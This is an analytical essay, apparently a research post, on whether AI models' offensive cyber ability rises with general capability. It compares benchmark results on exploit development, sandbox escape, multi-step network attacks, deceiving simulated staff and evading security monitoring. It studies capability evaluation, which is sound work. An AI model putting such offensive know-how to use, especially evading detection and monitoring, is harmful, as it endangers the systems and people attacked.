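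Schneier thinks this mindset is much harder to teach than technical knowledge such as cryptography, which suggests that it is a skill or even a talent. But he also thinks anyone can exercise it by looking at the world as an attacker would, which suggests a habit of attention. A comment under the essay by the programmer Emmett Shear fits the second view. Shear had to both build and secure his company's software, and found that he couldn't do both on the same day.

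The programmer Colin Percival replied in *Security is Mathematics* that the mindset is not specific to security and that mathematics departments have taught it for centuries. A proof fails if it overlooks a single case, and the cases people overlook, such as an enormous input or a connection that closes at the wrong moment, also cause most security problems. If Percival is right, general training in careful reasoning should improve hacking, much as the byproduct claim predicts.

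The dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* takes the opposite view, arguing that defending a system against attackers takes new skills and a different way of thinking. An attacker deliberately seeks out strange states that the system would rarely enter by accident, and may search possibilities that the designer never imagined.

A further reply, Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, argues more specifically that security people dislike failures that don't seem to hurt anyone, because an adversary may be able to combine them. Attackers combine exploit primitives in much the same way. In one seemingly harmless failure, companies sent emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, presumably thinking that nothing would come of any replies. Then somebody registered the domain and started receiving the replies, along with bounced messages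 that contained bank statements and information about military sites in Iraq.

The experiments suggest that "security mindset" covers both a habit and a skill. The habit seems easy to prompt, since one instruction raised detection from 3% to 46%, and an instruction could hardly have taught a skill that quickly. But if the habit were enough, the warning in the 2021 experiment should have helped more people find the unchecked number. The ability to invent an attack without a familiar example seems much harder to prompt.

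### From people to models

Much of what keeps programmers from finding vulnerabilities should matter less for a model. A model is trained on far more text about security than any programmer has read. A tester can simply tell it to look for vulnerabilities, and it doesn't get bored or tired after a thousand files. If programmers miss vulnerabilities mostly through ignorance and inattention, a model that traces code only as well as an ordinary programmer could still be much better at finding them.

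People also specialise because their time is limited. Someone who spends years learning to exploit browsers can't spend the same years learning to build them, so separate professions don't show that the skills are unrelated. A developer can train one model on both. The weak link between experience and success in the human studies is also limited evidence about models, because models range from barely able to program to expert.

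The distinction between following code and asking how to attack it does apply to models. A model may find more vulnerabilities when a user asks for them than in ordinary code review, so a test without that request could give false reassurance. A test could also overstate a model's ability, because the model may do very well on flaws that resemble the many published examples and poorly on those that depend on one program's own rules, like the negative number in the holiday system. Anthropic's results mostly concern memory corruption, which has been written about extensively, so they are better evidence that a model can apply familiar patterns in new places than that it can invent an attack from scratch.

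## How closely do cyber scores follow general scores from model to model?

AI models differ in skill far more than professional programmers do, and testers have given many of them the same tests. Models that do well on general tests mostly do well on cyber tests too, as we would expect if hacking ability rises with general skill. But this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all measured scores have risen together.

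### How far benchmarks agree

A common measure of agreement between two benchmarks is rank correlation. You rank the models on each benchmark and compare the two rankings. In Spearman's version, if *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks suit benchmarks better than raw scores do, because a rise from 90% to 95% may be much harder than one from 40% to 45%.

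Epoch AI calculated the correlation between models' scores for every pair among 17 benchmarks, with at least five models in common per pair. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Roughly, then, a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

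This makes it plausible that hacking ability follows the other abilities, but Epoch didn't measure that. Its categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for cyber.

### Two scores that both rise over time

Release date is a bigger problem because a model from 2026 beats a model from 2023 at almost everything. Any two abilities that improved over those years will therefore correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The following table uses invented scores for eight models, four from each year.

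| Model | Year | Coding score | Hacking score | Coding rank | Hacking rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2023 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2023 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2023 | 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 52 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 2026 | 74 | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| G | 2026 | 79 | 47 | 7 | 5 |
| H | 2026 | 83 | 58 | 8 | 7 |

Rank 1 is the lowest score. Across all eight models, the squared differences in rank add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/504, or 0.76, which is about as high as Epoch's median. But the correlation is 0 among the four models from 2023 and also among the four from 2026, so knowing which of two models released in the same year was the better coder wouldn't help you guess which was the better hacker.

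Epoch warns about this effect in its own data. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

We can't simply remove the effect of release date and trust what remains, because date tracks both general progress, which is the cause the byproduct claim proposes, and any growth in security training. For the same reason, a strong correlation across many years hardly supports the claim. Comparing models of the same age partly separates the two causes, but such models often score within a few points of one another, so noise in the tests can hide a real connection. A weak correlation within a single year therefore hardly refutes the claim.

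### An index for hacking

A more promising approach is to check whether a model that is ahead of the trend in hacking is equally far ahead in everything else. This requires a single score for each kind of ability, even though different models were given different tests.

A capabilities index provides one. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and predicts the model's score as

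1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a stronger model should score higher. Software searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all known results. A model tested on only half the benchmarks still gets a capability score, although a less certain one. The method assumes that one number describes a model well enough, and Epoch bases this assumption on the high correlations between benchmarks.

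Epoch AI built its cyber index by applying a modified version of this method to results from about fifteen security benchmarks. They include AISI's CTF challenges and cyber ranges, Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and several tests that developers run on their own models. Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. At least one other, NL2Bash, has little to do with security. It tests how well a model turns plain English instructions into commands for a computer's command line. A model with good general skills would score slightly higher on the index because of this test, without being any better at hacking.

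The tests also count success in different ways. Most use the average over single attempts, but OpenAI's cyber ranges count as solved if the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, and SCONE-Bench allows eight. Some tests also include impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow arbitrary code execution, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. Epoch found similar results with any ceiling of 50% or more.

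On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. On Cybench and CyberGym, it was at or near the maximum score, so those tests couldn't measure any further advantage.

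The 7-month figure is for the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. An earlier internal version scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some people thought the two companies' models were about equal. Something in the last part of training therefore raised the model's hacking ability considerably. If Anthropic published general scores for both versions, we could see whether that part of training raised all of the model's abilities or mainly hacking.

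### Was Mythos Preview equally far ahead at everything else?

If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend on cyber but on trend elsewhere, something specific to security must have caused the jump in hacking. The jump needs no separate explanation if the model was about 7 months ahead on everything.

The best evidence is in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. The company adapted Epoch's general index, adding hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and plotted its own leading models over time. It then fitted one straight line up to a chosen break and another after it, trying a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Depending on the break, general capability rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after it as before. Mythos Preview therefore appeared to be above the general trend too, although the company stresses that the error bars are large, because few of its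 benchmarks were still hard enough to measure the model well.

Anthropic doesn't express this lead in months, but a rough conversion is possible. If progress runs at *r* times its old speed for *t* months, it gets (*r* − 1) × *t* months ahead of the old trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 6.3 months before. If the ratio of 4.3 corresponds to a break at Opus 4.6, the lead is 3.3 × 2, or about 6.6 months. If the ratio of 1.86 corresponds to a break at Sonnet 4.5, the lead is 0.86 × 6.3, or about 5.4 months.

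Either figure is close to Epoch's 7 months for cyber, so I see no sign in the published evidence that Mythos Preview was a hacking specialist. But I wouldn't put much weight on the match. The conversion assumes that the steepest ratio goes with the latest break and that Anthropic counted from public release dates. Anthropic compared the model only with its own earlier models, while Epoch's trend includes other companies' models. Some of Anthropic's internal benchmarks may be cyber tests, so the two indexes may partly rely on the same evidence. The cyber estimate alone has an interval of 3 to 13 months, so a difference of several months could easily go unnoticed.

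The system card attributes the general speed-up to specific advances by human researchers. If those advances were general, this would be a good example of spillover, because the same improvements in training would have raised both general and cyber ability. But only the company and its reviewers know what the advances were.

OpenAI's models fit the pattern less neatly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-5.4 scored 157 on the cyber index in March, GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, and GPT-6 Astra scored 171 by October. On the general index, Epoch AI put GPT-5.4 at about 156 and GPT-5.5 at 158, and Astra later reached 169. The cyber score therefore rose 5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 while the general score rose about 2, and from GPT-5.5 to Astra the gains were 9 and 11. The two indexes may use different units, but if cyber scores followed general scores exactly, the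 ratio between the gains should have stayed the same. It fell from more than 2 to less than 1. However, the general score for GPT-5.5 has an interval from 155 to 166, which is wide enough to account for the whole discrepancy.

### Models that seem to break the pattern

A few models have done worse at hacking than their other abilities suggested, though most of these cases are less striking than they first appear.

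Meta's Code World Model is the model most relevant to the argument that finding flaws depends on tracing code. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes training it on many records of Python programs running, so that it could simulate a program step by step, and then using reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and software engineering. If hacking were mostly tracing code, the model should have been good at hacking.

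The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Meta, 2026) compares Code World Model with three larger open models. In the hands-on tests, each model had only a command line and Python. It got ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge, and the challenge counted as solved if one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Cyber knowledge questions answered correctly | Cybench challenges solved (of 40) | Average steps completed on practice machines | Exploits built for compiled programs (of 12) |
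|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |

The Code World Model was no better than the others at anything on this list, and it was clearly behind two of them on the practice machines. But Meta describes it only as competitive with larger models at software engineering. It solved as many Cybench challenges as Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters to its 32 billion. That is roughly what the same-skill claim predicts for a model that codes about as well as larger models.

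The tests were also too hard to separate these models. None of the four took over a practice machine, and the best result on the compiled programs was two exploits out of 12. Meta's testers attributed the failures to trouble with long sequences of steps, guessing at things a debugger would have shown, and an inability to go beyond well-documented techniques. Better tracing would help with little of that. It should help most with finding vulnerabilities, which Meta didn't test separately. So the case is evidence against the idea that tracing is enough for a whole attack, but it doesn't show whether tracing helps a model find flaws.

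#### One cyber range out of eleven

GPT-5.2-Codex looks like a clearer exception. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) calls it the company's most advanced agentic coding model yet. But its pass rate on the company's cyber ranges was 72.7%, according to the news site VentureBeat, compared with 81.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Those percentages match 8 and 9 successes out of 11. If there were 11 ranges, the newer model failed one more than the older model.

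The scoring makes such a difference even less informative. A model gets credit for a range if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. Suppose a model solves a particular range in one attempt out of 20 on average. Its chance of getting credit is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, so two copies of the same model would get different results on that range about half the time. A set of 11 ranges could reveal a collapse in ability, but it can't reliably rank two models that are nearly equal.

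Scores on OpenAI's other cyber tests moved in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, slightly ahead of its predecessor. OpenAI also describes a "third jump" on one of its core cyber evaluations, after jumps with the two previous Codex models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI attributed the model's record capture-the-flag result to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working coherently when a task involves more text than it can hold at once.

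Compaction helps with any long task, whether or not the task involves security. Yet the new model scored only slightly higher than standard GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software repairs: 56.4% compared with 55.6%, according to The Decoder. The comparison isn't clean, because the cyber results are relative to a different model. Still, it suggests how hacking ability could jump as a byproduct of general progress while a coding score hardly moves, because the coding score doesn't measure the ability that improved.

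#### Knowing about attacks and carrying them out

In Meta's comparison, the model that knew the most about security solved the fewest Cybench challenges, and the model that knew the least solved the most. This may be chance, since there were only four models and their scores differed by only a few challenges. On the practice machines, the result was nearly the opposite, perhaps because Meta told the models what kinds of vulnerability were present and gave them the answer whenever they failed a step. The model with the fewest correct answers, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes gave general advice about a challenge instead of attempting it, so its true ability may be higher.

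*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a much larger collection of tests, points to the same gap. It combines knowledge questions with CTFs, cyber ranges and contests in which an agent must attack its opponents' services while defending its own. The best models answered about 70% of the knowledge questions correctly but succeeded in only 20–40% of the attack-and-defence scenarios and 22% of the robotics challenges. The researchers conclude that knowing about exploitation is different from being able to do it.

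That conclusion is very plausible, but the percentages alone don't establish it. Scores depend on the difficulty of the questions as well as the ability of the model, and a harder quiz would have closed the gap without changing any model's ability. It would be stronger evidence if the models that knew the most were not the best at attacking. CAIBench does provide a better clue, because matching a model with a suitable scaffold improved results in the attack-and-defence contests by up to 2.6 times. Different tools don't change what a model knows, so something besides knowledge must matter a great deal.

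This limits what we can learn from some older research. In 2024, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* found that a few underlying factors, one of them dominant, explained most of the differences between public models on standard tests. *Safetywashing*, from the same year, reduced many benchmarks to one general score and found that scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, including cyber knowledge, rose closely with that score. The cyber questions came from the same set that Meta later used. This is good evidence that knowledge about hacking increases with general capability, as one would expect of models trained on most of the public internet. But the questions were multiple-choice, so the results can't show whether the ability to hack increases with it too.

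### Do open-weight models lag further behind on hacking?

Comparing developers offers another test. The companies that release the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, and different companies make the leading closed models. The open-weight developers choose their own training data and priorities. If hacking ability follows general skill regardless of who trains the model, open-weight models should be as far behind closed ones on cyber as on everything else.

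At first glance, open-weight models are further behind closed models on cyber than they are overall. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, level with where the closed leaders were 6 to 7 months earlier. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model overall, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind.

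The two figures differ by three or four months, but this doesn't show that open developers need that much longer for hacking, because the figures describe different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only after Barry's comparison. The figures are also based on different definitions of the frontier. Raschka compares open models with closed models that the public can use, while the cyber index also includes Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

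Timing matters even more. Between releases, an open-weight model's lag grows by a day each day, because the closed model it matches gets older. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at its release, which Moonshot had announced for the end of July. By 16 October, the date of Barry's comparison, Kimi K3 would have been about 170 days behind, or between five and six months. Unless a stronger open model had come out by then, that day's general lag was nearly as long as the cyber lag.

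Epoch's own general index is a fairer comparison for its cyber index. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on the general index since January. That leaves a difference of two or three months between the general and cyber lags, but the general lag is an average over several months, while the cyber lag was measured on a single day in October, more than two months after the open model in question launched.

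Measuring every model at its release avoids this difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran them on 70 short cyber tasks and on ranges including "The Last Ones", its simulated corporate network, and looked for older closed models with similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a composite of general tests to estimate how far the same two models lag in general ability.

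| Model | Lag on short cyber tasks | Lag on "The Last Ones" | General lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months | 2.2 months |

Both models lagged further on cyber than in general, though GLM-5.2 only slightly on the short tasks, and both lagged most on the long attack. This is the best evidence that hacking ability doesn't follow general scores exactly from one developer to another. The difference between the cyber and general lags also seems to have been larger in the past. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 study that estimated the general lag at around three months.

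One explanation is that open developers used to do less security training than the leading closed developers and have begun to catch up. That would support the spillover-plus-training claim. But at least two other explanations have nothing to do with security.

Open models tend to lag less on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared them on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test data was public, but 8 to 10 months where it was private. Developers can train models for public tests, deliberately or not. If AISI's cyber tasks are less public than the tests behind the general index, open models would seem to lag further on cyber even if their hacking were as good as their other skills.

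GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much rankings depend on the choice of test. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), it reportedly beat two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym, but did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, it was slightly behind GPT-5.5, released in April. Epoch had warned in June that CyberGym was probably saturated, so a lead on that test means little.

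The other explanation for the extra lag on ranges is that open models have trouble keeping a long plan going. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, and it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI says it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. If long plans are the problem, the extra lag is in general agentic skill that the usual general tests don't capture. Testers could check this by giving the same models equally long tasks that involve no hacking, such as repairing a large and unfamiliar program, and seeing whether the open models fall behind by the same number of months.

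## Which offensive skills lag behind software engineering?

A single cyber score averages several skills that models acquired at different times. In early 2026, models that already did much of a programmer's daily work could almost never take control of a modern browser engine or finish an attack on a simulated company network. By September, the best models could do both, but they had barely improved at avoiding detection. Coding tests and hacking tests have no common scale, so "lag" here means only that models failed at an offensive task when they already handled ordinary software work well.

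### From a crash to control of a browser

Exploit development used to be the skill that most clearly lagged behind software engineering. A programmer investigating a crash can stop once they know the cause, but an exploit developer then has to work out what the program will do after its memory is corrupted, when the source code no longer describes its behaviour. Ordinary software work provides almost no practice at this.

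*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get in exploiting 41 flaws in V8, all since fixed. V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for compiled programs) in Chrome, Edge and many other products. The model gets the vulnerable source code, the patch and the usual tools, but no exploit to copy. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. V8 keeps its normal protections, including a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a web page's objects so that a flaw in V8 doesn't expose the rest of the program.

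The benchmark checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The table covers five of the nine tested models and shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier on in at least one of three runs.

| Tier | What the model must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
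| 4 | Trigger the flaw, so that the vulnerable version misbehaves and the fixed one doesn't | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | Build exploit primitives inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | Build primitives that work outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirect the program to a chosen address | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Achieve arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

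All the models could reach the vulnerable code and trigger at least some of the flaws, but the next two steps were much harder. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on primitives inside the sandbox, and that only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting a second set of runs in which the software prompted the models to keep going or wrap up. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 achieved it on one, and only with OpenAI's own coding scaffold.

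The weaker models did best on flaws in which V8 confuses one WebAssembly type with another. They built no primitives from flaws in the just-in-time compiler, which turns JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. A mistake in this compiler usually produces wrong code without a crash, so a model that has learned to debug by working backwards from a crash has no crash to work from. Mythos Preview fully exploited flaws of both kinds.

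*ExploitGym* is broader, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model has two hours to turn each flaw into unauthorised code execution. In the standard set-up, the testers switch off some of the usual protections. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw on 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on 15. Counting successes by any route, the totals were 226 and 36.

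A tenfold rise doesn't by itself show that exploit development improved faster than coding, because a coding score already above 50% can't rise tenfold. A better comparison is Anthropic's internal test, in which its models attack about a thousand open-source projects and are graded on the worst crash they can cause. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes of the mildest grade, about 100 of the next, and one that was more serious. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two mildest grades, roughly double Opus 4.6's number, and took full control of ten fully patched targets, where Opus 4.6 had taken control of none.

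### Does the lag in exploit development still exist?

Four months after Lee and Brumley published their results, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI itself suspects that memorization inflated this score, and the results for CVE-2023-6702 show how it could. Mythos Preview exploited that flaw using an unpublished plan that Lee had once discussed with another specialist and rejected as too complex. Astra, given the flaw's description and patch, failed to build a working exploit for it. Astra then recalled a different V8 flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that one to achieve arbitrary code execution. The benchmark gives full credit for either result, though only the first required the model to develop something new.

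OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra achieved arbitrary code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized, and used them in an exploit.

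OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and a widely used operating system without any hints. After 29 hours, it had broken out of the browser's sandbox, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

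Outside testers found clearer limits. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs a benchmark on current phones, databases and other software. Its *FrontierCyber* explains that nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model gets only a starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, "Elite", and Astra never broke into a fully hardened target.

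This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, possibly because OpenAI let up to 64 copies of the model work together for many hours, which can make a large difference. Irregular's difficulty ratings also didn't predict which challenges Sol would find difficult. It solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard ones. The Elite challenges may be a better guide to what Sol can't do, but there are only seven of them.

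An attack by GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much of this work is ordinary engineering. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to escape from a sandboxed program. It read the project's change history and noticed a bug fix merged 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the fix closed a security hole still present in the installed version, and it had a working exploit within five hours of the merge. Any programmer could have read the change history, but writing the exploit, which crossed several programming languages and corrupted memory, took specialist skill.

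### Programs without source code

Programmers rarely practise reverse engineering either, because they nearly always have the source code. But compiling a program preserves its logic, and the reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues studied mostly worked the way programmers do. So we might expect coding ability to carry over.

Recent results fit this. SRE-Bench, a test that OpenAI added for Astra, has 262 compiled programs built from 19 privately written ones, so a model can't have read about them. The model must meet all six objectives for each program. OpenAI found that, with four attempts at each program, Sol solved 68.7% and Astra solved 99.2% with about a quarter as many tokens as Sol. Digital Today reports that in an earlier AISI test, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

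Reverse engineering also helps in real attacks. In one of Irregular's challenges, Astra reverse-engineered the software on an up-to-date phone and found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them.

A score of 99.2% leaves almost no lag. We can't tell where the skill came from, though, because OpenAI describes Astra's training only in general terms. Astra could have learned reverse engineering from general coding practice, from exercises on compiled programs, or from both.

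### Attacks that take many steps

Moving through a network depends more on planning than on writing difficult code, and models learn some of that planning from long coding tasks. But a programmer can usually measure progress against a specification and tests, while an attacker may not know for hours whether a route will work.

For a time, no model could complete "The Last Ones", an AISI cyber range with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

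AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. The attack requires knowledge that few programmers have, such as what a command will do to a pump or a valve. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its industrial skills. In May, the newer version completed the range in three attempts out of ten, so the industrial part didn't reliably stop the model once it could get through the office network. This evidence is still thin because it comes from a single simulated site.

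CyScenarioBench, also from Irregular, demands more kinds of skill. Irregular says it studies real incidents and turns them into attack trees, which map the routes open to an attacker and what each one requires, then builds new, private networks to match. Some scenarios require the model to extract a password from a meeting recording. Others require it to deceive simulated employees, who vary in how suspicious they are, and software engineering doesn't teach that skill.

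An early report, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, found that no model it had tested could solve any of its scenarios, even though some recent models had nearly maxed out its single-task tests. Meta's Muse Spark showed the same gap. It solved four of six hard or expert-level single tasks at least once, but according to Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it could not yet complete a full scenario. It could scout a network and sometimes break in, but struggled to move between machines or use what it had found.

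Later models did much better. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 led with an average success rate of 36.7%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko. By September, Astra had reached 59%, up from Sol's 27% in the same test. It had also solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but the average is perhaps more informative because a real attacker may not get a second chance.

### Staying unnoticed

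Avoiding detection is the only skill that has clearly not followed this pattern. Irregular tests it with short, separate tasks in which the model must get past existing security and monitoring tools. It tests network attacks and vulnerability research in the same format. The company compared GPT-5.5 with Sol in one round and Sol with Astra in another.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.5 (first round) | Sol (first round) | Sol (second round) | Astra (second round) |
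|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Sol's scores differ by four to six points between rounds, so small differences mean little. Even so, Astra was only one point ahead of Sol on evasion, while it was far ahead on every other Irregular test that left room for improvement. Astra never solved two of the 22 tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks because it averaged 100% in the other two categories.

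Stealth probably lags because coding practice rewards noisy behaviour. A good coding agent reads every file that might be relevant, and when a command fails, it tries ten variations. This works well on an unmonitored system, but on a monitored network each failure may set off an alarm. To stay hidden, the model has to forgo some useful actions and guess what a defender can see. It also gets poor feedback on its mistakes, because an attacker who triggers a silent alert may learn nothing, whereas a failed program returns an error message.

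Most tests of long attacks don't measure stealth. AISI notes that its undefended ranges don't penalise a model for setting off alerts, so a model can complete one without any stealth. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, so Astra's 59% is partly a result against defences, but the score doesn't separate stealth from the other skills a scenario requires. ExploitBench doesn't test evasion, or whether an exploit would still work if the attacker didn't know the exact version of the target's software. Irregular says it could add alerts and monitoring to FrontierCyber.

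Human defenders may be harder to beat than any fixed tool, because they can investigate, change passwords and disconnect machines during an attack. Irregular found that Sol was weak at time-sensitive decisions, so it might have struggled against such a team. Without published tests against human defenders, it is unclear how far the results from undefended ranges apply to a well-run company.

### Judging what a flaw is worth

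Mythos Preview tended to rate flaws as more serious than the software's maintainers did. OpenAI evidently also treats severity rating as a separate problem. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its model trained for exploit development and security research, and lists more accurate severity ratings for newly found flaws as one of the aims. OpenAI would have had little reason to work on this if general progress had already solved it.

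Part of this lag may disappear as exploit development improves. A flaw's severity depends on what an attacker could do with it, and the most direct way to find out is to try exploiting it. Human experts also misjudge severity, but in the opposite direction. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which experienced researchers expected much less from a flaw than Mythos Preview eventually achieved with it. They suggest that defenders could decide what to fix first by having a model test how far up the ladder it can get with each reported flaw.

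That would help with memory errors in a browser, but less where the danger depends on how the owners use the software.

### Longer tasks, missing data or a different skill?

There are three main explanations for why an offensive skill might lag, and they have different implications for the byproduct claim.

The simplest explanation is that the tasks are longer. If an attack has *n* steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability *p*ⁿ. Over 32 steps, a model with a 90% success rate per step will finish about 3% of its attacks, while one with a 97% rate will finish about 38%. Small general improvements can therefore look like a sudden new ability. By this calculation, improving from three successes in ten to six on "The Last Ones" would require the success rate per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

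This probably explains much of the lag on ranges and scenarios. It supports the byproduct claim, because a model that gets more reliable at long coding tasks should also get more reliable at long attacks.

Task length doesn't explain the results on ExploitBench nearly as well. Several strong models got as far as the sandbox but almost never got out, whereas they should have failed at every stage if length were the main problem. They weren't simply running out of turns. In the runs where Opus 4.7 built a primitive inside the sandbox, it built the first one at turn 161 on average, which left it 139 turns. Mythos Preview built its first primitive outside the sandbox, on average, only 67 turns after its first one inside. Prompting GPT-5.5 to continue didn't help it get out either. The prompts raised the number of flaws on which it built primitives inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but the number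 on which it got outside fell from two to one.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the obstacle was reasoning rather than budget, and these figures support that conclusion. A more direct test would give a model ready-made primitives inside the sandbox and the full 300 turns to escape. If the model still failed, the length of the earlier work couldn't be the reason.

The second explanation, a shortage of training data, fits some of the differences between flaws. According to Lee and Brumley, the route from a WebAssembly type confusion to a first primitive is short and well documented, and the public models did best there. But these flaws are also simpler to reason about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of documentation. Missing data also can't have been a fixed barrier, because Mythos Preview used an unpublished technique and Astra handled private compiled programs almost perfectly.

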